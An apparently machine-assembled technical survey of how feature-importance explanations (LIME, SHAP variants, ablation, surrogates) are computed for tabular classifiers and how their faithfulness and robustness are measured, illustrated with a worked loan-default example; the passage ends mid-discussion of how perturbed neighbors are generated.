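# Faithfulness and robustness of feature-importance explanations on tabular data

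## How feature-importance explanations are computed

A feature-importance explanation is a list of numbers showing how much each input to a machine-learning model mattered for one of its predictions. On tabular data, where each row is a case and each column a feature, the list has one number per column. Suppose a bank's model gives a loan applicant a 0.9 probability of default. An explanation method might attribute most of this score to the applicant's high debts, a smaller part to a short employment history, and none to applying online. Such a list can have a legal use in the United States, where the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to tell declined applicants the main factors behind the decision (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023, *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*).

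Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects the model's actual behavior. The list is faithful if the score really depends more on debts than on employment, and not at all on how the application arrived. Robustness is how little the explanation changes when the input changes slightly. The list is robust if a nearly identical applicant, say one earning ten dollars more a month, would get nearly the same list. Neither property guarantees the other. For example, a method that returned the same three numbers for every applicant would be perfectly robust but unfaithful to any model that treats applicants differently.

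A *black-box classifier* is a trained model that is explained using only its inputs and outputs. Methods for explaining such a model work after training, and Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) warn in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that the resulting explanations may not follow the true rationale of a prediction. An *attribution* is the list of feature-importance scores for one prediction. Most methods also need a *baseline*, a reference value or a sample of reference rows used to replace a feature's value when the method "removes" that feature, because few classifiers accept a row with a missing value. A *surrogate* is a simple model that imitates the classifier, either near one input (a local surrogate) or everywhere (a global surrogate).

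### A classifier small enough to check by hand

Let a = 1 if the applicant has high debts, b = 1 if the employment history is short, and c = 1 if the application came in online. Each is 0 otherwise. The classifier's output is the probability of default:

f = 0.1 + 0.3a + 0.1b + 0.4ab

The feature c does not appear in the formula, so the classifier ignores it. The classifier outputs 0.1 for an applicant with neither problem, 0.4 for one with only high debts, 0.2 for one with only a short history, and 0.9 for one with both. The prediction to explain is the 0.9, and the baseline is 0 for every feature. The output rises by 0.8 from the baseline to this applicant. High debts alone add 0.3, and a short history alone adds 0.1. The remaining 0.4 appears only when both are present, and the methods below divide it differently.

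### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. The premise is that a complicated classifier may still look simple in the neighborhood of one input. LIME generates artificial rows, obtains the classifier's output for each, gives more weight to the rows that resemble the one under explanation, and fits a linear model g that minimizes

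Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

Here π(z) is the closeness weight of the artificial row z, and Ω(g) penalizes complexity, for example by capping the number of features in g. The coefficients of g are the attribution.

The version for tables involves more machinery than this outline suggests. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, set out what the default implementation does with numerical columns:

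1. LIME cuts each column into four bins at the quartiles of the training data.
2. It draws 5,000 artificial rows. For each column it picks a bin at random, and then a value inside that bin from a truncated normal distribution.
3. It recodes each artificial row as ones and zeros: 1 where the value falls in the same bin as the applicant's, 0 where it does not.
4. It gives the row a weight of exp(−k/2ν²), where k is the number of columns whose bin differs from the applicant's and ν is a setting called the kernel width.
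5. It fits a ridge regression, meaning least squares with a small penalty on large coefficients, to the recoded rows and displays the largest coefficients.

Because LIME draws each column separately, the artificial rows don't preserve the correlations in the real data, and some will describe implausible applicants. LIME also uses only the bin that the applicant's income falls into, not the exact amount. Garreau and von Luxburg observe that two applicants who share all their bins get the same explanation apart from sampling noise, while two very similar applicants on either side of a bin boundary may get quite different ones.

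LIME's fit can also be less local than the name suggests, because distant rows still influence it a good deal. According to the LIME documentation, the default kernel width is 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns. With that width, an artificial row that differs from the applicant in every column has a weight of exp(−1/1.125), or about 0.41, however many columns the table has. A row identical to the applicant has a weight of 1.

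In the three-feature example, suppose each feature takes its two values equally often and the weight halves with every feature that differs from the applicant. The applicant's own combination of debts and employment then has weight 1, the two combinations with one change have weight ½ each, and the combination with two changes has weight ¼. The best linear fit has coefficients of about 0.567 for a, 0.367 for b and 0 for c. Rows with b = 1 have two thirds of the total weight, so the coefficient of a is its own 0.3 plus two thirds of the shared 0.4. Likewise, the coefficient of b is 0.1 plus two thirds of 0.4.

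If each changed feature multiplies the weight by some other factor w, the coefficient of a becomes 0.3 + 0.4/(1 + w). This is about 0.5 for a very wide kernel (w close to 1) and about 0.7 for a very narrow one (w close to 0). The coefficient therefore depends on how the user defines "nearby", even when the classifier stays the same.

The effect can be more drastic on real data. In *S-LIME*, Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) explained a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) trained on a wine dataset. Raising the kernel width from 0.75 to 100 reordered the features, and lowering it to 0.1 made every coefficient zero. At 0.1, almost all the weight was on the explained row itself, so the regression had practically nothing to fit.

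### Shapley values

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which uses a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The features are the players and the prediction is the payoff. For any subset S of the features, also called a coalition, let v(S) be the classifier's output when the features in S keep the applicant's values and the others take their baseline values. A feature's Shapley value is the change in v when that feature joins the coalition, averaged over all the orders in which the features could join.

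With two active features, there are only two possible orders. Adding debts first raises the output from 0.1 to 0.4, a gain of 0.3. Adding them after employment raises it from 0.2 to 0.9, a gain of 0.7. The average gain for debts is 0.5. For employment, the gains are 0.1 and 0.5, with an average of 0.3. Adding the unused feature c never changes the output, so its value is 0. The three values add up to 0.8, the difference between the baseline of 0.1 and the prediction of 0.9.

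Lundberg and Lee call this summing property local accuracy. They also require that a missing feature receives zero, and that if a model change increases a feature's effect or leaves it the same, the feature does not receive less than before. They proved that Shapley values are the only additive attribution with all three properties. But this uniqueness holds only for a fixed definition of v(S), which depends on the baseline. If the baseline for the same applicant changes to a person with high debts and a long employment history, the output rises only from 0.4 to 0.9. Employment then receives the whole 0.5 and debts receive 0.

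*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) distinguishes three common definitions of v(S). One uses a single fixed reference row, as above. The marginal (or interventional) definition averages the output over many reference rows, ignoring any correlation between the features in S and the rest. The conditional definition averages only over cases that match the applicant on the features in S. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP using the conditional definition, then approximated it by assuming that the features are independent, which gives the marginal definition.

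The choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values matters most for features that the classifier does not use. In a hypothetical population, half the applicants have high debts, half have short histories independently of debts, and everyone with high debts, and nobody else, applies online. Our applicant's marginal Shapley values are 0.30 for debts, 0.20 for history and 0 for application channel. The conditional values are about 0.14, 0.22 and 0.14. The conditional definition gives the application channel as much credit as debts because knowing one reveals the other, even though the classifier doesn't use the channel. Filom and colleagues describe marginal values as "true to the model" and conditional ones as "true to the data". Marginal values seem the more natural choice for questions about the classifier's behavior, although computing them involves feeding the classifier unrealistic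 rows.

#### KernelSHAP

Exact Shapley values require the output for every coalition, and their number doubles with each extra feature. KernelSHAP makes this manageable by turning the problem into a weighted linear regression much like LIME's. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) treats KernelSHAP as one case of a general recipe, in which a user chooses a simple model, a way of perturbing the input and a loss function. What sets KernelSHAP apart is its weights. A coalition of s features out of M receives

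(M − 1) / [C(M, s) · s · (M − s)]

where C(M, s) is the number of coalitions of that size. With ten features, a coalition of one has 70 times the weight of a coalition of five. Coalitions that are nearly empty count as much as nearly full ones, whereas LIME favors only rows that resemble the applicant. For the empty and the full coalition the formula gives infinite weight, so the fit must match the baseline output and the actual prediction exactly. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) writes these two requirements as explicit constraints on the regression.

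In the example, all six intermediate coalitions happen to have the same weight, ⅓. The constrained fit returns the exact Shapley values, 0.5, 0.3 and 0, yet its predictions are too high by 0.2 for four of the six coalitions. KernelSHAP uses regression to calculate an average, and the fitted line need not match the classifier closely. Not every sensible set of weights would produce the Shapley values. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) reports that LIME's standard kernel and the Shapley kernel divide non-linear effects among features in significantly different ways.

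When there are many features, KernelSHAP samples coalitions instead of evaluating them all. *shapr* (2025), a package for R and Python, samples them with probabilities proportional to the weights above and always includes the empty and full coalitions. The documentation of RAPIDS, a set of libraries for graphics processors, gives the default number of evaluations as twice the number of features plus 2,048. For 20 features, that is 2,088 evaluations, compared with 1,048,576 possible coalitions. Sampling may be unnecessary for tables with few features, and the R package *kernelshap* computes exact values by default for up to eight features.

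#### TreeSHAP

Many classifiers for tabular data are ensembles of decision trees, whose structure allows explanations to be computed faster. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) presents TreeSHAP, whose running time grows with the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the depth, instead of exponentially with the number of features. For a table of 20 features and trees of depth 6, TreeSHAP replaces a factor of about 21 million, which depends on the number of features, with a factor of 36, which depends on the depth.

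TreeSHAP comes in two variants, which can disagree. The interventional variant needs a sample of background rows and computes marginal Shapley values. It compares the applicant with one background row at a time. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) explains that this is fast because, for a given pair of rows, a leaf is reachable only under one specific combination of features from the applicant and the background row. The algorithm can therefore compute each leaf's share directly and add the shares up. In the loan example with a baseline of 0, the four leaves have values of 0.9, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. Their shares for debts are 0.45, 0.20, −0.10 and −0.05, which sum to the same 0.5 as before.

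The path-dependent variant needs no background rows. When it reaches a split on a feature outside the coalition, it follows both branches and weights them by the proportion of training rows that went each way. The result can depend on the tree's structure as well as on the function it computes. Filom and colleagues demonstrated this with two trees that give identical outputs for every input but different feature rankings.

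The same thing can happen with the loan classifier. Suppose that out of 100 training applicants, 40 have both high debts and a short employment history, 40 have neither, 10 have only high debts and 10 have only a short history. One tree splits on debts first and then on employment; another splits on employment first and then on debts. Both compute f exactly. For an applicant with both problems, path-dependent TreeSHAP returns 0.345 for debts and 0.095 for employment on the debts-first tree. On the employment-first tree it returns 0.165 and 0.275, which reverses the ranking. Interventional TreeSHAP, with the same 100 people as background, returns 0.27 and 0.17 for both trees. A bank that used the path-dependent variant to name the main factor behind its decision could therefore give two different answers for the same decision rule.

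### Feature ablation and global surrogates

Feature ablation is the simplest of these procedures. It replaces one feature with its baseline value, keeps the others fixed, and records how far the output falls. Replacing the high debts lowers the output from 0.9 to 0.2, a drop of 0.7, and replacing the short employment history lowers it to 0.4, a drop of 0.5. Replacing c doesn't change the output. With a single reference row, ablation takes one prediction per feature, plus one for the original input.

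The two drops sum to 1.2, more than the 0.8 to be explained, because the shared 0.4 disappears in both removals and is counted twice. Ablation can also undercount. If a classifier returned 1 whenever debts were high *or* the employment history was short, then for an applicant with both, removing either feature alone would leave the output at 1, and ablation would assign zero to each. Shapley values would assign 0.5 to each.

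A global surrogate is a simple model, such as a linear regression or a small decision tree, trained to reproduce the classifier's outputs on a whole dataset. A single set of coefficients or rules then explains every prediction. On a dataset with equal numbers of all combinations, a linear surrogate for the loan classifier is 0.5a + 0.3b, which is off by 0.1 in every case. A decision tree with two levels of splits would match the classifier exactly. The surrogate also depends on the data. If 90 percent of applicants had short histories, independently of their debts, the linear coefficient for debts would rise from 0.5 to 0.66. Some methods fall between local and global. ILLUME, for example, is a surrogate that is linear around each row but not overall.

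*Surrogate fidelity*, a narrow form of faithfulness, is how closely a surrogate's outputs match the classifier's. In the LIME example, the weighted fit accounts for about 93 percent of the weighted variation in f, but it predicts 0.856 for the applicant instead of the classifier's 0.9. Surrogates with different coefficients can have similarly high fidelity, and the score does not show which coefficients a reader should care about.

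By this point the same prediction has three attributions:

| Method | Debts (a) | Employment (b) | Online (c) | Exact answer to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 | How far does the output fall if this feature alone returns to the baseline? |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | What is this feature's average gain over all orders of joining? |
| Weighted linear fit | 0.567 | 0.367 | 0 | What is this feature's coefficient in the best linear fit, with weights that halve per change? |

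All of these rows are correct, but a reader can go wrong by using the answer to one question as the answer to another. An applicant who sees a Shapley value of 0.5 for debts might expect that clearing them would lower the score by 0.5, when it would lower it by 0.7. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and they recommend that studies report those assumptions with the numbers. Anyone designing a faithfulness test must similarly choose which question an explanation should answer before scoring it.

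### Slopes and contributions

Attributions also differ in whether they measure a *slope* or a *contribution*. A slope is the rate at which the output changes as a feature changes. A contribution is the part of the output that is due to a feature having its present value instead of a reference value. In a linear model where a feature has coefficient w, for example, the slope is w for every applicant. Lundberg and Lee show that the feature's SHAP value, which is a contribution, is w times the difference between the applicant's value and the average, assuming the features are independent.

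Suppose the predicted risk rises by 0.002 for each extra $100 of monthly debt payments, and the average payment is $1,500. An applicant who pays $2,000 has a contribution of +0.01, one who pays $1,500 has a contribution of zero, and one who pays $1,000 has a contribution of −0.01. All three have the same positive slope. Both numbers are correct for each applicant, but a comparison that treats slopes and contributions as interchangeable will show disagreement even on a model this simple.

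The three-feature classifier behaves the same way. An applicant with a = b = 0 is identical to the baseline, so all Shapley values are zero. A linear fit around that applicant, with the weights halving as before, still has slopes of about 0.433 and 0.233 because the output would rise if either problem appeared.

LIME returns slopes when the user switches binning off. The source code (copied in Hugging Face's *lime tabular*) rescales each column by its standard deviation before the fit, so the slopes are per standard deviation, not per dollar or per year. Binning is on by default. In that case, Garreau and von Luxburg's formula for large kernel widths implies that each coefficient equals the average output when the feature lies in the applicant's bin minus the average output when it lies in any other bin, which is closer to a contribution than to a slope. It therefore helps to check whether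 each study used binning before comparing their LIME results.

Slopes have another weakness with tree-based classifiers. A tree's output is flat except for jumps at the splits, so, as Gaudel and colleagues note, the slope over a small enough neighborhood is zero for every feature. Contributions do not have this problem because they compare two points that may lie on different sides of a jump.

### Random steps and user settings

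*Repeatability* is how little an attribution changes when someone runs the same method again on the same input. It differs from robustness, which concerns changes to the input. Only methods with a random step can lack repeatability.

| Method | Random steps | Main settings |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Drawing the artificial rows | Number of rows, binning, kernel width, distance measure, number of features shown |
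| KernelSHAP | Drawing coalitions, if there are too many to list; drawing background rows | Background data, number of coalitions, output scale |
| Interventional TreeSHAP | Drawing background rows | Background data, output scale |
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP | None | Output scale |
| Feature ablation | None with a fixed baseline | Baseline |
| Global surrogate | Depends on the training procedure | Type and size of surrogate, data for fitting it |

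Fixing the random seed makes a run reproducible without reducing the variation between seeds. Drawing more samples does reduce it. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that LIME's coefficients settle around fixed values as the number of artificial rows grows, and in their experiments they usually ran LIME 100 times per input to show the spread. For SHAP, the background data can add variation that users may not notice. If a user of *kernelshap* supplies no background data and has enough rows to explain, the package draws 200 of those rows at random as the background, according to ModelOriented's release notes. Filom and colleagues cite a recommended range of 100 to 1,000 background rows for interventional TreeSHAP. Larger samples give more accurate values but take proportionally longer.

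Default settings differ between packages that implement nominally the same method. The Python version of LIME measures closeness by Euclidean distance, while the R version, documented by tidymodels, uses Gower distance, which is designed for mixed column types. For tree models, shapiq uses the path-dependent variant by default, and the SHAP package has an "auto" setting. Even with binning turned off, Python LIME by default draws its artificial rows around the average of the training data rather than around the applicant.

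The output scale is another setting with large effects. Unless the user changes the setting, SHAP's tree explainer explains the model's raw output. For boosted tree classifiers, this is usually the log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment. KernelSHAP, unless set otherwise, explains whatever output the user passes to it, often a probability, and the SHAP documentation describes a conversion to log-odds. Contributions that add up on one scale do not add up on the other, and the ranking of features may also change.

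### Conflicting names for the same properties

Faithfulness, robustness and repeatability have other names in the primary literature, where the same name can also refer to different properties. *Fidelity* is the most common synonym for faithfulness. Ribeiro and colleagues require "local fidelity", meaning that an explanation corresponds to the classifier's behavior near the input. Gaudel and colleagues, in a single paper, measure fidelity both as the fit between the surrogate's outputs and the classifier's and as the overlap between the features in an explanation and those known to matter. The LIME example above would score well on both measures, but a surrogate with accurate outputs and the wrong features would score well only on the first.

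*Stability* often means robustness, and sometimes repeatability. Garreau and von Luxburg describe explanations as stable when the input moves within its bins, and as unstable when too few artificial rows make the results noisy. They reserve "robustness" for a third property, that small changes to the *classifier* lead to small changes in the explanation. *Consistency* is perhaps the most misleading of these terms. Lundberg and Lee use it for the rule that a feature's attribution must not fall when the model changes to rely on that feature more. In ordinary English the word suggests that similar applicants receive similar explanations, but a method can always obey this rule and still give them very different ones.

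## How faithfulness and robustness are measured

A measure of faithfulness compares an attribution with the classifier's outputs, so it must assume an interpretation of the attribution's numbers. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes three possible interpretations: the numbers may be predictions of how far the output moves when a feature changes, only a ranking of the features, or a way to identify a few important features. Measures of robustness don't need this assumption because they compare attributions only with one another. They do need a definition of a small change, which is harder to give for tabular data than it may seem.

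In the formulas below, f(x) is the classifier's output for applicant x, φ is the attribution, and φⱼ is its value for feature j. The notation x∖S means the applicant with the features in set S replaced by their baseline values. The worked example is still the loan applicant with a predicted risk of 0.9 and a baseline of 0 for every feature. The three attributions, in the order debts, employment, online, are (0.7, 0.5, 0) from ablation, (0.5, 0.3, 0) from Shapley values and (0.567, 0.367, 0) from the weighted linear fit.

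### Surrogate fidelity

The usual score for a surrogate g is the weighted R-squared:

R² = 1 − Σ π(z)(f(z) − g(z))² / Σ π(z)(f(z) − f̄)²

The sums run over the scoring rows z, π(z) is the weight of each row, and f̄ is the weighted average output. A surrogate that matches the classifier on every row scores 1, and one that does no better than always predicting f̄ scores 0. The score can be negative on rows the surrogate was not fitted to. The linear fit in the example scores 0.93.

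Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, define surrogate fidelity more generally, as an average loss between the two models' outputs. The loss could be squared error, classification accuracy or a false positive rate. For the four combinations of debts and employment, the loan classifier outputs 0.9, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, while the linear surrogate outputs 0.856, 0.489, 0.289 and −0.078. If the bank declines applicants above 0.5, the surrogate makes the same decisions as the classifier, even though it gives one group a negative probability of default. With a cutoff of 0.45, the surrogate declines applicants whose only problem is high debts, whom the classifier would approve.

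The fidelity score also depends on how the rows are weighted. The best linear fit to the same classifier has an R-squared of 0.93 with the weights, but 0.89 if all rows count equally. Fidelity scores from narrow and wide neighborhoods are therefore not comparable.

R-squared measures how closely a surrogate's outputs match the model's, regardless of the surrogate's coefficients. If all applicants with high debts applied online and no one else did, a surrogate could put weight on the application channel instead of debts without losing any fidelity on real rows.

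### Correlation with output drops

The *faithfulness estimate* tests the attribution itself. It ablates one feature at a time, records each drop in output, and correlates the drops with the attribution:

Δⱼ = f(x) − f(x∖{j}),  score = corr(φ, Δ)

The score is a Pearson correlation, so it ranges from −1 to 1, and higher scores are better. *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018) used such correlations to compare LIME and SHAP on tabular datasets, on the grounds that a feature's true influence is rarely available.

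In the example, the drops are 0.7, 0.5 and 0. Ablation scores exactly 1, the linear fit 0.997 and the Shapley values 0.992. Ablation's perfect score is not evidence that it is the better method, because its attributions are the same drops that the measure uses to score every method.

Correlation also doesn't depend on the scale of the numbers or on any constant added to them. The list (10.7, 10.5, 10) scores 1, although it gives the unused application channel almost as much importance as debts. Even a list in the wrong order can score high. Swapping the two largest drops to give (0.5, 0.7, 0) still produces a correlation of 0.85.

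The choice of baseline can matter far more than the choice of method. Sarpong and Commey list the all-zeros row, the population mean and a sample of training rows as common baselines. Suppose an evaluator scores the same Shapley values using a person with high debts and a long employment history as the baseline. The drops become 0, 0.5 and 0, and the correlation falls from 0.992 to 0.11, even though the classifier and the attribution are unchanged. A benchmark that scores every method against one baseline thus favors methods that computed their attributions from that baseline.

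*Faithfulness correlation* extends the test to groups of features. It draws sets S of a fixed size and correlates two quantities across the sets, the total attribution of the removed features and the resulting drop:

score = corr( Σⱼ∈S φⱼ , f(x) − f(x∖S) )

*DocXEval* (2026), a benchmark for models that read documents, interprets a value close to 1 as a sign that the attribution predicts the effect of removing sets of features. For pairs of features in the loan example, the Shapley values score 0.954, the linear fit 0.936 and ablation 0.908, which reverses the order for single features. Ablation scores lowest because it counts the shared 0.4 twice when debts and employment are removed together.

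### Removing features in order of importance

Some measures use only the order of the features. *Comprehensiveness* removes the k features with the highest attributions, here called the set R, and *sufficiency* keeps only those features and removes all the others:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x∖R)
sufficiency = f(x) − f(x with only R kept)

Higher comprehensiveness is better because removing important features should lower the output. Sufficiency, despite its name, is better when it is low, because keeping only the important features should preserve the output. With k = 1, all three attributions in the example select debts. Removing debts lowers the output by 0.7 (comprehensiveness), and keeping only debts lowers it by 0.5 (sufficiency). With k = 2, comprehensiveness is 0.8 and sufficiency is 0, the best possible values.

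Both measures were developed for text classifiers, where removing a feature means deleting a word. Shanklin and colleagues note that the original version averages the results over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of words. These percentages don't work well for tables, because 1 percent of 20 columns is less than one column. Deleting a word also has no direct equivalent in a table, so the evaluator has to choose a baseline value to replace each removed feature.

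The *area over the perturbation curve*, or AOPC, avoids choosing a single k. It removes features one after another, from most to least important, and averages the drops:

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · Σₖ₌₀ᴸ [ f(x) − f(x∖Sₖ) ]

Sₖ contains the top k features and L is the number of steps. Higher values are better. In the example, the successive drops are 0, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.8, which average 0.575. The worst order, with the unused feature first, gives 0.325, and a random order gives 0.467 on average. Since random orders score so high, an AOPC value means little without a random ordering for comparison. *Selectivity* is another common name for such tests. Some versions report the average remaining output instead of the average drop, so lower values are better. For the first order in the example, that would be 0.9 − 0.575 = 0.325.

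Another pair of measures adds noise to features instead of replacing them. The *prediction gap on important features* (PGI) is the average absolute change in output when noise is added to the top k features, and the *prediction gap on unimportant features* (PGU) is the same quantity for the rest. High PGI and low PGU are good. If disturbing a feature raises the predicted risk, PGI counts this as a sign of importance because it uses the absolute change, while comprehensiveness would go down. With tree-based classifiers, noise that is too small to move a value across a split leaves the output unchanged, so both gaps are zero for any attribution.

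These measures give the three attributions in the example identical scores, because debts rank first and employment second in all three. That is reasonable for a bank that only has to name its main reasons, but it is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to use the attribution values, for instance to tell an applicant how much a change would help.

*Sufficiency* has a second meaning in this literature. *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses it for the extent to which two cases with the same explanation also have the same prediction. Higher values are better under this definition.

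### Infidelity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a measure that takes the size of the numbers seriously. It changes the input by a random vector I, uses the attribution to predict the change in output, and averages the squared error:

INFD = E[ ( φ·I − [f(x) − f(x − I)] )² ]

Lower infidelity is better, and 0 is perfect. In the loan example, removing debts corresponds to I = (1, 0, 0), so the predicted drop φ·I is the attribution for debts. The list (10.7, 10.5, 10) has an infidelity of 100, even though it correlates perfectly with the drops.

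The result depends on which changes the evaluator draws. The table below gives the infidelity of the three attributions under three choices.

| Features removed | Ablation | Shapley values | Weighted linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 0 | 0.027 | 0.012 |
| Every possible set, equally often | 0.046 | 0.023 | 0.015 |
| All three together | 0.16 | 0 | 0.018 |

Each method scores best once, and Yeh and colleagues proved more generally that many existing methods minimize infidelity for some distribution of changes. The gradient (the classifier's exact slopes) does so for very small changes to one feature, ablation for removing single features, and Shapley values for removing sets of features with KernelSHAP's weights. They also suggest other distributions, such as a baseline with added noise or several baselines at once. A low infidelity therefore means that an attribution predicts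 the effect of one kind of change well, so a study that reports infidelity without describing the changes leaves the measure only partly defined.

Infidelity is suited to slopes because it multiplies each attribution by the change in the feature. In the earlier linear example, the applicant pays $2,000 a month on debts, the average is $1,500, and the risk rises by 0.002 per $100. Moving to the average is a change of $500, so the formula gives 5 × 0.002 = 0.01, the correct drop in risk. The applicant's SHAP value is a contribution and already equals 0.01, so multiplying it by 5 gives 0.05, which is five times too much. The error comes from the test, since the SHAP value is correct. For contributions, the formula should replace the size of each change with a one if the feature moved to the baseline and a zero if it did not. Yeh and colleagues advise comparing slopes and contributions separately,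 although they call them "local" and "global" explanations, terms that usually mean something else.

Infidelity is also measured in squared units of the model's output, so a value on the log-odds scale is not comparable with one on the probability scale. It has no upper limit that would mark an attribution as useless. Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank the same explanations in opposite orders.

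### Distances between explanations and between predictions

Piaggesi, Guidotti and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations Go Linear*, who introduced the surrogate ILLUME, used a measure of faithfulness that removes no features and needs no baseline. It takes every pair of rows in a test set and computes two distances, one between their attributions and one between their predictions. The score is the rank correlation between the two lists of distances:

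score = rank corr( d(φ(xᵢ), φ(xⱼ)), |f(xᵢ) − f(xⱼ)| ) over all pairs i < j

High is good. The idea is that cases with similar predictions should have similar explanations, and cases with very different predictions should not.

The four combinations of debts and employment form six pairs. With Euclidean distance and Spearman's rank correlation, Shapley values score 0.943, with only one neighboring pair of ranks out of order. Ablation also scores 0.943. The weighted linear fit, repeated around each applicant, scores 0.21 because its coefficients are slopes, and slopes don't necessarily change when the output does. The methods differ much more here than on the faithfulness estimate, where they seemed almost equally good.

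A method can score highly while crediting the wrong features. If it swapped the columns for debts and application channel in every attribution, all the distances would stay the same, and so would the score. A method that assigned the classifier's output to the application channel and zero to every other feature would score a perfect 1 with Euclidean distance. A faithful method can also lose points for giving different explanations to applicants with the same risk. Two applicants may both have a risk of 0.9, one because of high debts and the other because of a recent bankruptcy. A good explanation should distinguish them, but giving them the same explanation would improve the score. It seems safest to treat the score as evidence about how explanations are spread across a dataset, and to use other tests for individual features.

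The choice of distance function also affects the result. Piaggesi and colleagues compare attributions by cosine similarity, which depends only on their direction. The lists (0.5, 0.3, 0) and (0.05, 0.03, 0) therefore count as identical, even though the first accounts for ten times as much risk. Subhash and colleagues list several alternatives, including rank correlations and the number of features shared by two top-k lists. Every measure of robustness requires the same choice.

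### Measures of robustness

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, adapted the Lipschitz constant, a standard measure of how fast a function can change. Their *local Lipschitz estimate* is the largest ratio between the change in the attribution and the change in the input, among inputs x′ within a distance ε of x:

L(x) = max ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, for ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε

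Low values are good, but Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that no single value is ideal for all purposes, and they use the measure only to compare methods. They searched for the worst x′ with an optimization procedure, which they limited to 40 evaluations for LIME and SHAP because these methods are slow. A limited search can miss the worst case, so the reported value is at best a lower bound on the true maximum.

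*Max-sensitivity*, from Yeh and colleagues, leaves out the division:

SENS_max(x) = max ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖, for ‖x − x′‖ ≤ r

Here r is the radius of the neighborhood. Low is again good. *Average sensitivity* replaces the maximum with the mean over random neighbors:

SENS_avg(x) = E[ ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ]

The three measures react differently to jumps, which are common on tabular data. Suppose an attribution changes by 0.2 when an applicant's income crosses one of LIME's bin boundaries. For two applicants on either side of the boundary whose rescaled incomes differ by 0.01, the Lipschitz ratio is 20. If the incomes differ by 0.001, the ratio is 200, and it grows without limit as they get closer. Max-sensitivity is 0.2 in both cases. If only one neighbor in 50 lies across the boundary, average sensitivity is 0.004. An auditor worried that a single applicant's explanation is misleading would want the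 maximum, while a developer comparing two methods over thousands of rows might prefer the average because a few unusual neighbors cannot dominate it.

Sampling noise, like a jump, can make the Lipschitz ratio very large, but for reasons unrelated to the input. Two runs of LIME on the same input already give different explanations, so the difference between the explanations for x and x′ does not shrink to zero as x′ approaches x. A study needs repeated runs on identical inputs to separate the effect of noise from that of a jump.

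All three measures also depend on the size of the attributions. If one method reports probabilities and another reports log-odds, the second will usually look less robust simply because its numbers are larger. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, dealt with this by using relative changes. Their *relative input stability* is

RIS(x) = max ‖(φ(x) − φ(x′)) / φ(x)‖ / max( ‖(x − x′) / x‖, ε_min )

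The divisions by φ(x) and by x apply to each feature separately, and ε_min is a small number that keeps the denominator above zero. The maximum covers only neighbors that the classifier puts in the same class as x. Despite the name, higher values mean less stable explanations.

Agarwal and colleagues had a second objection to the older measures, which is that they treat the classifier as if it behaved the same way at x and x′. Where its behavior differs, a faithful explanation *should* change. *Relative output stability* therefore divides by the change in the classifier's output:

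ROS(x) = max ‖(φ(x) − φ(x′)) / φ(x)‖ / max( ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖, ε_min )

Here h is the output before conversion to a probability, such as the log-odds. A third version uses a neural network's internal representations, which are not available for a black-box classifier.

In the loan example, consider a neighbor with high debts but a long employment history. The output falls from 0.9 to 0.4, and the Shapley values change from (0.5, 0.3, 0) to (0.3, 0, 0). Max-sensitivity measures this change as 0.36, without adjusting for the change in the classifier's output. The relative changes are 40 percent for debts and 100 percent for employment, which combine to 1.08. The relative change in the input is 1, so relative input stability is 1.08. The log-odds fall by 2.60, so relative output stability is 0.41. These stability values assume that the bank would decline both applicants. With a cutoff of 0.5, the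 applicants fall into different classes, and the relative stability measures would skip this neighbor.

In the example, the unused feature c has an attribution of zero before and after, so its relative change is 0/0. ε_min does not prevent this because it applies to a different division. An evaluator has to modify the formula, which may affect the results of methods such as SHAP that often assign exact zeros. Very small attributions are also a problem, since a change from 0.001 to 0.002 counts as much as one from 0.5 to 1. The relative change in the input also involves division by zero for any column with the value 0.

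The relative measures do not have comparable scales. Agarwal and colleagues found in experiments on three datasets that median instability was always lower with the input version than with the other two. They attribute this to the size of the input differences in the denominator.

Researchers have not agreed on how robust an explanation should be when the classifier itself is erratic. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue that it depends on the purpose. A developer debugging a model may want to see every influence on the output, including noise. Someone trying to understand the underlying phenomenon needs an explanation that focuses on the stable influences, and it might have to be more robust than the classifier. Subhash and colleagues recommend making explanations as robust as possible while still requiring them to be faithful, because a strict limit on sensitivity would suppress even changes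 that follow a change in the prediction.

### Random noise or real neighbors

The formulas do not specify where the inputs x′ come from. One option is to generate them by adding noise to existing rows. Agarwal and colleagues generated 50 neighbors for each of 100 test rows per dataset, using Gaussian noise with a parameter of 0.05. This method lets the evaluator directly control the size of the change, provided the columns have similar scales. Noise of 0.05 is negligible for an income in dollars but large for a debt ratio between 0 and 1.

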